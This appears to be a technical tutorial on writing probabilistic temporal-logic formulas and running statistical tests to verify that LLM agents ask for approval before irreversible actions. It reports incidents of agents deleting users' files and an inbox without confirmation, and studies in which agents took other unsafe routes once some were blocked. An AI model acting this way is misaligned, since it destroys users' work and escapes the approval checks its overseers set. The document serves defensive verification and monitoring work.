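# Specifying and statistically verifying multi-turn agent behavior with probabilistic temporal logic

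## What a probabilistic claim about an agent says

Probabilistic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how likely a system is to do things in a given order. A formula joins a condition on a sequence of events (approval comes before deletion) to a bound on how often the condition must hold (in at least 95% of cases). Engineers have long used these languages to check systems with random behaviour, such as wireless network protocols. Researchers now apply them to agents based on large language models (LLMs), in which the model reads a request, calls software tools and exchanges messages with a user over several turns. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of an agent as a temporal-logic formula over basic statements about its actions. The formula holds or fails on the finite sequence of events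 that the agent produces.

### An agent that should ask first

Consider an office agent that works for one user. It can read files, delete them, and send payments, but it must get the user's approval before it deletes or pays. The user asks it to remove a folder of old invoices. Two runs might go as follows.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user requests removal of the folder | The user requests removal of the folder |
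| 2 | The agent lists the folder and finds 12 files | The agent lists the folder and finds 12 files |
| 3 | The agent asks whether to delete all 12 | The agent deletes the folder |
| 4 | The user approves | The agent reports that it has finished |
| 5 | The agent deletes the folder | |
| 6 | The agent reports that it has finished | |

Checking only the outcome would give the two runs the same score, since both end with the folder gone and a report to the user. They differ only in the order of events, which temporal logic can describe.

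Runs like B also happen in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports about coding agents. In one report, Claude deleted an entire tree of local folders without confirmation, destroying months of production code. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) covers a similar failure, which Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described in February 2026. She had told an OpenClaw agent running on her own computer to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. The agent worked well for weeks on a test inbox, then deleted the contents of her real one without asking.

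### Why one passing run proves little

The same agent can produce run A or run B from the same request. A language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a distribution it computes, and one early difference can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of events. Abichandani and Chong (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, note that agents may call different tools or contradict themselves across runs that start from identical states.

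In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The tools were deterministic, so all the variation came from the models. On average, a model produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls per task, and 60% of the first differences between runs fell within the first two steps. Variation in the sequence of calls predicted failure, but variation in their arguments (a date format, a search phrase) did not. The half of the model-and-task pairs with more consistent sequences reached 90.2% correctness, compared with 61.2% for the other half. The models are from an older generation (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3), and Yagubyan ran them at temperature 1.0, a common default for the setting that controls randomness. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. *MemCode* (2026) reports six repeats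 of a 1,540-question memory test at temperature zero in which the number of correct answers still varied by up to 13, partly because of the hosting service and the automatic grading.

Newer models are more careful in some situations and still erratic in others. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel or delete a record when two records fitted the description, so a careful agent would ask which one the user meant. Each condition had 80 runs, with five runs for each of 16 requests. When the search showed one record but gave a count of two, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted without asking. When the only warning was a line in the tool's description saying that the search returns only the first match, they acted without asking in 38%, 81% and 68% of runs, respectively. Some of this variation is between the 16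 requests rather than between repeats of one request, but either way a tester can see several passes and still miss the violation. If each run has a 38% chance of a violation, a single test run passes 62% of the time, and three in a row pass about 24% of the time.

Success rates vary much less than the outcomes of single runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a whole evaluation three times, with a fresh agent and simulated user each time, and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. A tester can therefore hope to determine whether an agent meets a requirement about its rate, even though a requirement about "what the agent does" may have no single answer.

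### Traces and temporal operators

A run is one episode of the agent interacting with its user and tools, from a fixed start until it ends or is cut off. Its trace is the recorded sequence of events. Yagubyan's traces consist of tool calls and a final reply, which is enough for comparing procedures. The office agent's traces must also include the user's messages, because approval arrives in one of them.

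An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step of a trace. The examples here use four: *list* (the agent lists a folder), *approve* (the user approves), *delete* (the agent deletes something) and *report* (the agent reports back). In run A, *approve* is true at step 4 and false everywhere else. Atomic propositions capture less than the ideas they stand for. One user in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* approved every deletion without reading the prompts, and if *approve* required only a "yes", it would be true each time.

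Temporal operators combine atomic propositions into statements about order. The symbol ¬ means "not".

| Operator | When it holds at a given step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the following step | X *list*: the next event is a folder listing |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F *report*: the agent reports back at some point |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬*delete*: the agent never deletes anything |
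| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬*delete* U *approve*: the user approves at some point, and no deletion comes earlier |
| p W q (weak until) | p U q holds, or p holds at every remaining step | ¬*delete* W *approve*: no deletion comes before approval, which may never come |

The last two rows differ on a run in which the user answers "no, leave it" and the agent deletes nothing. The agent behaves well, but ¬*delete* U *approve* fails because the user never approves. The weak until, ¬*delete* W *approve*, holds on this run, so it is the better first attempt at the requirement. It also holds on run A and fails on run B at step 3. It is still only one reading of the requirement, since a single approval satisfies it no matter how many deletions follow.

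### Markov chains and the agent's history

Assigning a probability to a formula requires probabilities for runs, and the standard source of these is a Markov chain. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* defines a discrete-time Markov chain as a set of states, a probability for each transition between states, a distribution over starting states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. The transition probabilities out of each state add up to one and depend only on that state, not on how the chain reached it.

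A crude chain for the office agent, with invented numbers, shows how this works. After the request the agent asks for approval with probability 0.90, deletes the folder at once with probability 0.04, and inspects another file with probability 0.06, which returns it to the state it was in. Suppose that an agent that has asked always waits for the answer. Let x be the probability that no deletion comes before approval. Then

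x = 0.90 + 0.06x, so x = 0.90 / 0.94 ≈ 0.957,

and the agent meets a 95% bound. Shift one percentage point from asking to deleting, and x falls to 0.89 / 0.94 ≈ 0.947, which misses it.

The equation is crude because it assumes that the agent returns to the same state after inspecting a file, so it treats an agent that has inspected one file like an agent that has inspected forty. A real agent chooses its next action based on everything in its context window, the text that the model can read at one time, and that text changes during the run. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's instruction to confirm first was lost when the context window filled up and the software compressed the text to make room. A state consisting of "the inbox and the cleanup request" would be the same before and after the compression, even though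 the probability that the agent asks for confirmation would have changed.

History can also carry over between sessions. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before it deletes a file, the user tells it to just handle the job, and the agent saves a note that the user prefers it to act without asking for confirmation. The next task is to cancel an appointment, and the agent's input now includes that note.

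An agent is therefore a Markov chain only if its state includes the whole history: every message and tool result so far, any saved notes, and the condition of the files and accounts it can access. With states defined this way, almost every state occurs only once, so nobody can list the states or measure their transition probabilities one by one.

A user may approve, refuse or change the subject, and these choices have no fixed probabilities unless the tester supplies them. A Markov decision process leaves them open. In each state, something outside the model picks one of the available options, and that option sets the probabilities of the next state. The manual of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, recommends this kind of model for systems with decisions to optimise or an unknown environment. A formula then has a separate probability for each way of making the choices, and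 a cautious tester wants the bound to hold for all of them. Replacing the user with a user simulator, usually a second language model, makes these choices probabilistic again.

### The meaning of the bound

With φ standing for a temporal formula such as ¬*delete* W *approve*, the requirement on the office agent becomes P≥0.95[φ]. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, give the definition for a general threshold θ. The formula P≥θ[φ] holds in a state s exactly when

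Pr{ runs starting in s that satisfy φ } ≥ θ.

For the claim about the office agent to hold, the probabilities of all possible runs from the fixed start in which no deletion precedes approval must add up to at least 0.95.

This bound applies to whole runs, so a run with five unapproved deletions counts as one failure, just like a run with one. It is also far stricter than the same figure applied to steps. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that systems with 95% accuracy on individual steps become chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps were independent, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of such runs would be free of error. For 95% of 20-step runs to be free of error, each step would need a success rate of about 99.74%.

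The 0.95 threshold is part of the requirement, not a level of confidence. It would stay the same even if someone knew the agent's true rate exactly. Uncertainty about that rate is separate and arises only when the tester works from a sample.

### Computing the probability or sampling runs

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability from an explicit model. The user supplies the states and their transition probabilities, and the program solves equations like the one for x, usually many at once. PRISM's manual starts with a random walk of 11 states and 21 transitions. Given the property `P>=1 [ F "end" ]`, PRISM checks whether the walk reaches its end with probability one. Given `P=? [ F<=k "end" ]`, it returns the probability of reaching the end within k steps. The result covers every run of the model, including runs too rare to appear in any test. But the result is about the model,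 and as the invented chain above shows, changing a transition probability by one percentage point can reverse the verdict.

Statistical model checking doesn't need a list of states. As PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* describes it, the tester generates many random runs, evaluates the formula on each, and draws an approximate conclusion from the results. Younes and Simmons require only the ability to generate sample runs. This suits agents well because nobody can write down an agent's states, but anyone with access can restore its starting point and run it again. Each run includes its full history, so the tester doesn't have to decide which parts matter.

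The test returns a verdict whose risk of error Younes and Simmons bound with two numbers that the tester chooses. The false fail rate α is the largest allowed chance of failing an acceptable agent, and the false pass rate β is the largest allowed chance of passing an unacceptable one. Separating a true rate of 0.951 from one of 0.949 would take too many runs to be practical, so they also set an indifference region around the threshold, within which either verdict is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.95 and a margin of 0.02 on each side, α applies to agents at 0.97 or above and β to agents at 0.93 or below. They use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and tends to need more runs the closer the true rate is to the threshold. They also put a time limit on the "until" operator, because a simulated run might otherwise never end. For an agent, a cap on the number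 of turns serves the same purpose.

### Origins and the order of work

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for programs that existing methods handled badly. Those methods treated a program as a function that computes and stops, whereas an operating system should keep running and respond to whatever arrives. Pnueli described an execution as a sequence of states and identified two kinds of property: invariance, which holds throughout, and eventuality, in which one situation always leads to another, as when every request is eventually granted. He adapted the operators F and G from tense logic and counted the present as part of the future, as the table above does. In 1994, Hansson and Jonsson added probability bounds with probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express soft deadlines, such as service within two seconds of a request with probability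 at least 98%. Younes and Simmons introduced their sampling procedure in 2002 for systems too complex for numerical methods, using a continuous-time relative of PCTL.

To test the office agent, the tester first writes the formula and then fixes the labelling, the procedure that determines at which steps of a trace *approve* or *delete* is true. The tester next fixes the population by specifying which requests, which user and which settings the runs come from. After that, the tester chooses the error rates, runs the statistical test and reports a verdict. The order matters because a change to the formula may call for new atomic propositions, and "95% of runs" has no definite meaning until the population is fixed.

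## Turning a requirement into a formula

A manager might state the office agent's rule as "the agent eventually asks before acting irreversibly, with probability above p". At least four formulas fit that sentence, and an ordinary run can satisfy some of them and violate others. Two atomic propositions are enough to show most of the differences: *ask* is true at each step where the agent requests approval, and *irr* is true at each step where it does something it cannot undo, such as deleting a folder or sending a payment. The labelling has to specify which actions count as irreversible.

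### Four readings of one sentence

The word "eventually" suggests F *ask*, which is true if the agent asks at some point in the run. An agent that deletes the folder and then asks whether that was all right satisfies this formula, because nothing in it corresponds to the word "before".

The formula ¬*irr* U *ask* restores the order but also requires the agent to ask, so it fails on a run in which the user only wants a report summarised. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a similar rule for a refund agent: an approval must occur, no refund may come before it, and the refund may not exceed $42. This rule would fail on a session in which the customer only wants to track a parcel.

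The weak until, ¬*irr* W *ask*, removes that fault. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for a travel agent that may not book a train or flight until it has checked the distance. Just as ¬*delete* W *approve* allows every deletion after one approval, ¬*irr* W *ask* allows every *irr* action after one request, even if the user refuses.

Under the strictest reading, each action needs its own permission. For every object x, such as a file or payment, the formula is ¬*irr*(x) W *approve*(x), where *approve*(x) means the user approves the action on x. Five short runs show how the four readings differ.

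| Run | F *ask* | ¬*irr* U *ask* | ¬*irr* W *ask* | Approval for each x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the invoices, gets approval, deletes them | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Deletes the invoices, then asks whether that was all right | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Summarises a report and deletes nothing | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Asks about the invoices, gets approval, deletes them and then the contracts | holds | holds | holds | fails |
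| Asks about the invoices, the user refuses, deletes them anyway | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Only the last column matches what the user presumably wants, and its meaning depends on what x stands for. If x is a payee, approval for one payment to a supplier also covers a second payment to the same supplier, whereas if x is an individual payment, each payment needs its own approval. For this reason, Anand and colleagues track each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

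Writing the rule in this much detail forces decisions that the English leaves open. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises a policy from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that tells the agent to confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The formula requires a successful email lookup before the agent opens an order, and the user it finds must own that order. The policy's wording doesn't include the ownership condition but clearly needs it. The example formula also omits lookup by name and postcode, so an agent that identified the user that way would follow the policy but violate the formula.

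The strict reading, which checks approval for each x, also requires a log of who approved what. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from three public collections through a temporal-logic monitor. The collections rarely record approvals, so for rules that depend on earlier permission, the monitor could only flag risky types of action.

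An agent that refuses every task still satisfies both ¬*irr* W *ask* and the version with separate approvals. Anand and colleagues saw travel agents that never booked anything, and add a second formula requiring that a booking eventually succeeds. Dantas and colleagues define a safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly while satisfying its safety formula. They cite a τ-bench study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left this rate below 5% in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

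### The probabilistic form

PCTL puts the probability bound around the temporal formula. In the grammar given in *Computational Complexity of Model-Checking Quantum Pushdown Systems* (2025), the operator P may enclose only a "next" or an "until". This excludes the weak until, which abbreviates (G ¬*irr*) ∨ (¬*irr* U *ask*), where ∨ means "or". PCTL does not allow an "or" between two temporal formulas inside one P.

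The way round this is to bound the probability of a violation instead. The formula ¬*irr* W *ask* fails exactly when some step has an irreversible action and neither that step nor any earlier one has a request. At the first such step, *irr* ∧ ¬*ask* is true (∧ means "and"), and *ask* has been false at every step before it. That is the condition for

¬*ask* U (*irr* ∧ ¬*ask*).

In the other direction, a run that satisfies this until contains an irreversible action with no request at or before it, so ¬*irr* W *ask* fails. Every run therefore satisfies exactly one of the two formulas, and their probabilities add up to one:

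Pr(¬*irr* W *ask*) = 1 − Pr(¬*ask* U (*irr* ∧ ¬*ask*)).

The left side is at least p exactly when the probability on the right is at most 1 − p, which gives the PCTL requirement

P≤1−p[¬*ask* U (*irr* ∧ ¬*ask*)].

If "above p" excludes p itself, the ≤ in the formula becomes <. With p = 0.95, the agent may act without asking in at most 5% of runs. In the invented Markov chain for the office agent, the probability y of a violation satisfies y = 0.04 + 0.06y, so y ≈ 0.043, which is 1 minus the 0.957 found earlier. The agent passes because 0.043 is below 0.05.

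The final ¬*ask* determines how to count a run in which a request and an irreversible action share a step. For example, an agent might write "Shall I delete these?" and call the delete tool in the same turn. The formula ¬*irr* W *ask* holds on that run, although the user had no chance to answer. Dropping the ¬*ask* gives P≤1−p[¬*ask* U *irr*], which counts the run as a violation. Turns that mix text and tool calls are common in some models. Xiao and colleagues checked customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, an older model, and found that 97–99% of those with a correct outcome had text for the user and a tool call in the same turn, which the written policies forbid. Whether the request and the action share a step depends on how the trace records a turn, so a tester should check this before choosing a formula.

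### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 runs. In 900 of them the agent does nothing irreversible, and in 40 of the other 100 it takes an irreversible action without asking first. Then ¬*irr* W *ask* holds in 960 runs (96%), so the agent meets a 95% requirement even though it asked first in only 60% of the runs with an irreversible action.

If r is the share of runs with an irreversible action and c is the share of those in which the agent asks first, the share of all runs that satisfy the requirement is 1 − r(1 − c). When r is 5%, an agent that never asks scores 95%. Adding harmless tasks to the test raises the score without changing the agent.

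The 900 runs satisfy the formula vacuously, because the situation it regulates never came up. The developers of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates restricted English into logic, faced this problem when they added probabilities. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) considered putting the probability at the front of the sentence, where it would cover the whole requirement. They rejected this partly because a requirement with a rare condition could then hold with high probability even if the required response always failed.

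One remedy is a conditional probability. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) extends PCTL with statements about the probability of φ given ψ, which on a Markov chain is

P[φ | ψ] = P[φ ∧ ψ] / P[ψ].

With φ = ¬*irr* W *ask* and ψ = F *irr*, the example gives 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%. The calculation is much harder on a Markov decision process.

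Conditioning on F *irr* is also flawed, because the agent's behaviour affects whether *irr* occurs. Suppose the user's request calls for a deletion in 100 runs. The agent asks first in 90 and deletes without asking in 10. In 50 of the 90, the user says no and the agent obeys. Those 50 runs contain no irreversible action, so conditioning excludes them. The agent asked in 40 of the 50 remaining runs, so the conditional rate is 80%. This understates the true rate of 90%, and the gap grows as users refuse more often.

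It is safer to condition on something the agent does not control, such as a user request that calls for a deletion. Xiao and colleagues use contracts that pair an assumption, written only in terms of the agent's environment, with a guarantee that the agent must provide when the assumption holds. At the end of a session, their checker returns one value if the assumption failed, another if the assumption held and the agent broke the guarantee, and a third otherwise. A tester can then exclude sessions with failed assumptions from the denominator.

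Mavridou and colleagues chose a different solution. In FRET the probability covers only the response, which gives formulas of the form

P≥1[G(*trigger* ⇒ P≥p[response])].

One aviation requirement in FRET is, in effect, that whenever something intrudes on the runway, the system detects it within 10 time units with probability above 0.9999. For the office agent, the trigger would be a request that calls for a deletion, and the response would be ¬*irr* W *ask* from that point on. The FRET form is stricter than a conditional probability, which averages over runs, because its bound must hold at every point where a request can arrive. Suppose the agent asks 99% of the time early in a conversation but only 80% of the time late in a long one, and one request in ten comes late. The average is 97.1%, which satisfies a 95% bound, but the FRET form fails because the probability for late requests is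 only 80%.

### Rates per run and per action

"Asks in 95% of cases" may also refer to actions rather than runs. If an agent asks before 99% of its irreversible actions, takes 20 such actions per run, and its failures to ask are independent, it asks before every irreversible action in only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of runs.

Lapses may not be independent. In 1,000 runs with 20 irreversible actions each, a 1% lapse rate means 200 unapproved actions. If each falls in a different run, 80% of runs are clean, but if all 200 fall in the same 10 runs because the agent lost its instructions and stopped asking for approval, 99% are clean. The per-action rate is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot convert between that rate and the share of clean runs without looking at the runs. P≥0.95[φ] applies to whole runs and does not bound the per-action rate.

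The choice between the per-action rate and the share of runs with no unapproved action depends on the harm. If every unapproved payment costs about the same, the per-action rate tracks the loss. If the first unapproved deletion can destroy months of work, the share of runs without one is more informative. The per-action rate also needs a counting rule, because deleting a folder of 12 files could count as one action or twelve.

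A compliance score can also be mistaken for the probability of satisfying every rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks each trace against a weighted list of rules and reports the weight of the satisfied rules as a fraction of the total. An agent that breaks one rule with 5% of the weight in every run, and follows the rest, always scores 0.95, but its probability of satisfying all the rules is zero.

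Combining many rules into one formula has a similar effect on per-run rates. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four of four attempts, depending on the domain. When they also required that no attempt break any rule, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. Nearly every successful run broke the rule against mixing text and tool calls, so the combined result hid how the agent did on the other rules. Separate formulas for the approval rule and for formatting rules like this one give a more useful result.

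### Specification patterns

Most requirements resemble ones that someone has already formalised. In the 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected recurring forms into a catalogue of specification patterns, and *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the formula for each. Two of them are easy to confuse here:

- Precedence, "S precedes P", is ¬P W S. With *ask* for S and *irr* for P, it becomes ¬*irr* W *ask*.
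- Response, "S responds to P", is G(P → F S): whenever P happens, S happens then or later.

Written with the response pattern, the approval rule becomes G(*irr* → F *ask*), which an agent can satisfy by deleting first and asking afterwards. The pattern suits duties that follow an event, as in Elkoussy and Perez's example that every search must eventually lead to a citation. For the office agent, it could express the requirement that the agent report back after every deletion.

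The catalogue also gives each pattern in several scopes, meaning the stretches of a run to which it applies. This helps with the problem that one request covers everything afterwards. Let *open* be true when the user gives the agent a new task and *close* when the task ends. Precedence in the scope "after *open* until *close*" is

G((*open* ∧ ¬*close*) → (¬*irr* W (*ask* ∨ *close*))),

so a request made during yesterday's task no longer permits today's deletion. The agent can still ask about the invoices and delete the contracts within one task. A deletion while no task is open falls outside the scope and breaks nothing, which calls for another formula.

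*Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties* (Grunske, 2008) presents ProProST, a catalogue of patterns for requirements with probabilities, based on 152 properties from academic examples and 48 others. Mavridou and colleagues later tested the FRET tool on requirements from that work, papers citing it, a public benchmark and an aviation company. FRET could express 334 of the 391 requirements, and five patterns accounted for 69.8% of those 334. The most common, at 25.1%, was a plain bound on the probability that something happens within a given time.

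The office rule fits one of the five, which bounds the probability that a condition holds until some event:

`OfficeAgent shall with probability >= 0.95 until ask satisfy !irr`

The "until" in FRET is weak, so runs without any request can pass. FRET also accepts a sentence that seems to mean the same:

`OfficeAgent shall with probability >= 0.95 before irr satisfy ask`

This version requires the request to come at an earlier step than the irreversible action. The two versions differ only on runs where the agent makes its first request in the same step as an irreversible action and has taken no irreversible action before that. Restricted English removes the ambiguity for the software, but the writer still has to know which words produce which formula. The aviation company's engineers found FRET quick to learn, but reported that a novice's intuition would get some conditions and modes wrong.

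### Translation by language models

Language models can write the formula directly, and published accuracy figures range from under 30% to nearly 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as correct. Dantas and colleagues report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were semantically correct, but those translations were into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so the result is little evidence of how accurately models translate into temporal logic.

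The high scores come mostly from short sentences with placeholder propositions. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports exact-match rates of 94.5% to 96.7% on three academic benchmarks, using GPT-4o with an intermediate notation. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, argue that such benchmarks leave out grounding, the step that ties each proposition to something in the system. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), two earlier translation systems got the logical structure right in 95–100% of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also attempts grounding, and its accuracy fell to 73.6%, 59.0% and 38.8% in three simulated settings when the propositions had to be right too. For the office agent, a translator could produce the correct structure, ¬p W q, but define p to cover only the delete tool when it must also cover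 the payment tool.

The most informative recent test is in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026). Newcomb and Ochoa gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models reliably, and stronger models have since appeared. The errors are more useful because they cluster in requirements about permission, and the approval rule is about permission.

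One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. Many had the implication backwards, so they described when an override was allowed but did not forbid it otherwise. The equivalent mistake for the office agent is G(*approve* → F *delete*). This formula holds even if the agent deletes a folder without approval, because *approve* is never true in that run and so the implication never applies. Another requirement let only the person who started a call speak, while everyone else could listen. Models often formalised one half and dropped the other, and 27% of the formulas were correct. Over the whole test, 23 formulas could hold on runs that broke the requirement. These are worse than formulas that fail to parse, because they can pass runs that should fail.

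Asking a model several times and comparing the answers is of limited help. GPT 5.2 had the highest accuracy but the lowest consistency, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Mavridou and colleagues report better results in one of their projects when a language model first translated the requirement into FRET's restricted English and software then converted that into logic. People who don't read temporal logic can also review the intermediate sentence. Xiao and colleagues get a similar benefit by translating each finished formula back into English.

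### Checking a draft

The easiest way to check a formula is to test it on a small set of traces with known verdicts, like the five in the table above. The writer decides whether each run is acceptable before evaluating the formula, then investigates every disagreement. A useful set includes near misses, such as a request in the same step as the deletion, an approval for a different folder, a refusal, or a run cut off while the agent waits for an answer.

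Anand and colleagues automate this process. One language model translates a manual into formulas, while another writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program checks the traces against the formulas and returns those whose results differ from the labels. The first model may then revise the formula or dispute the label, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues point out that final agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the formulas match the manual. If the first two models misread a sentence in the same way, the traces won't reveal the error.

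Experts also need test cases. Mavridou and colleagues compared FRET's formulas with independently computed answers on more than 7,000 small, randomly generated Markov chains. The comparison exposed a mistake in how they handled stretches of a run that never end. They had used a modifier that imposes a constraint only if the stretch ends, but they needed one that applies whether or not it ends. The two formulas looked almost alike. Checking that the formulas for the 21 aviation requirements matched the intended meaning also took about 30 hours of discussion with the company over several months.

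The tester should check for vacuous satisfaction in the recorded runs as well as in the formula. Replacing *ask* with "false" in ¬*irr* W *ask* gives G ¬*irr*, which holds only if the agent never does anything irreversible. A run that passes this stronger formula would have passed the original whether or not the agent asked. In the example with 1,000 runs, 900 of the 960 passes are of this kind, and the tester should report that count next to the 96% pass rate.

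Negating a formula catches different mistakes. The negation should describe every violation and nothing else, and it is often easier to judge than the original. Negating ¬*irr* W *ask* gives "the agent does something irreversible without having asked", which is close to what the manager had in mind. Negating the mistaken G(*approve* → F *delete*) gives "the user approves and the agent then never deletes", which describes a failure to act rather than an action taken without asking.

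Software can do part of this work. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) test whether a formula and its negation can each be true on some trace. If no trace satisfies the formula, every run will fail, and if no trace satisfies its negation, every run will pass. To compare drafts φ₁ and φ₂, they look for a trace that satisfies only one of them (φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂). For example, a trace in which the agent deletes first and asks afterwards satisfies F *ask* but not ¬*irr* U *ask*, and the writer can decide which verdict is right. These tests should be run on the temporal formula inside the P operator, because *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide satisfiability or validity for all PCTL formulas.

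Passing the automatic tests is weak evidence that a formula is correct. In Quansah and Bonnah's own evaluation, 86% of the formulas their system produced were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. More than half therefore passed the tests but expressed a different requirement.

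## Which temporal logic to use

Requirements on the office agent may mention particular files, time limits, other people's choices, or the agent's chances partway through a run. The formula ¬*irr* W *ask* covers none of these. Each needs a richer logic, and richer logics are usually harder to check, so a tester should pick the weakest one that can express the requirement.

### Linear temporal logic on traces that end

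Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite traces. Conversations end, so the usual choice for judging a single run is LTLf, which interprets the same operators on finite traces. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence of n steps, each of which is the set of atomic propositions true at that step. The operators keep the meanings given earlier, except that "later" now means no later than the last step. F φ is short for *true* U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ.

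On a finite trace, "eventually" means by the end of the trace. The formula G(*delete* → F *report*) requires a report after every deletion. If a cap of 30 turns cuts off a run just after a deletion, the formula fails, even if the agent was about to report. The cap therefore acts as a deadline for the report, and raising it can raise the pass rate without any change in the agent.

Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F *report* means that the agent reports infinitely often. On a finite trace, it holds exactly when the last step is a report, because F *report* at the last step can only refer to that step. A 200-step run whose only report is at the end therefore satisfies it. A requirement for regular updates needs a bound, as in G F≤10(*report* ∨ *end*), where F≤10 means "within ten steps" and *end* is true only at the last step. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove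 Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines *end* as ¬X *true*, meaning that there is no next step.

"Next" comes in two versions. The strong next, X, requires another step. The weak next, written N here, is always true at the last step because there is no successor, as *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) notes. A rule that a report must immediately follow each deletion needs X, because ending the run without reporting should count as a failure. A rule that the user's answer must immediately follow each request needs N, or the agent would fail whenever the user closed the window without answering. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out that ¬X *delete* and X ¬*delete* are not equivalent on finite traces, as they are on infinite ones, because the first holds at the last step and the second fails. Notation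 also varies. *Formal Explanations* uses X with a subscript w for the weak next, while Elkoussy and Perez mention the same symbol as a name for the strong one.

An LTLf formula inside a single probability operator expresses a requirement on the agent, such as P≥0.95[G(*delete* → F *report*)]. This form is the easiest to test because each completed run either satisfies the inner formula or violates it. However, this form cannot bound the agent's probability of satisfying a formula from a point partway through a run.

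LTLf also cannot express some properties of single runs. According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), LTLf defines the same properties as star-free regular expressions, which cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones. It therefore cannot express "every second payment goes to an auditor, and others may too."

### Looking back from the action

Permission rules concern what happened before an action, so they are often easier to write with operators that refer to earlier steps. *Tempus fugit* (2026), a game that teaches temporal logic, uses four: *previous* (Y), *once* (O), *historically* (H) and *since* (S). O φ means φ holds now or held at some earlier step, and H φ means φ has held at every step so far. φ S ψ means ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that.

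A past-time formula for a whole run is evaluated at the last step. The approval rule becomes H(*irr* → O *ask*), which holds on exactly the same runs as ¬*irr* W *ask*. Replacing O *ask* with Y O *ask* requires the request to come at an earlier step, so asking in the same turn as the deletion is not enough.

The *since* operator handles withdrawn permission. Suppose the user approves a deletion and then writes "wait, stop". The formula

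H(*irr* → (¬*withdraw* S *approve*))

requires every irreversible action to follow an approval that the user has not withdrawn since. The future-time version needs two parts, (¬*irr* W *approve*) ∧ G(*withdraw* → (¬*irr* W *approve*)), one for the start of the run and one for the time after each withdrawal.

Past-time LTL and LTLf can express the same properties of finite traces, but translating a formula in either direction can make it exponentially longer. A past-time rule has a definite truth value at the moment of the action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) monitors simulated agents that plan medical evacuations. It uses only rules about the past and the present state, so later events never overturn a verdict, but its framework cannot express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical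 facility". Past-time LTL can express such a duty when evaluated at the end of the run, but it cannot express that an approval was for the file the agent then deleted.

### Probability inside the formula

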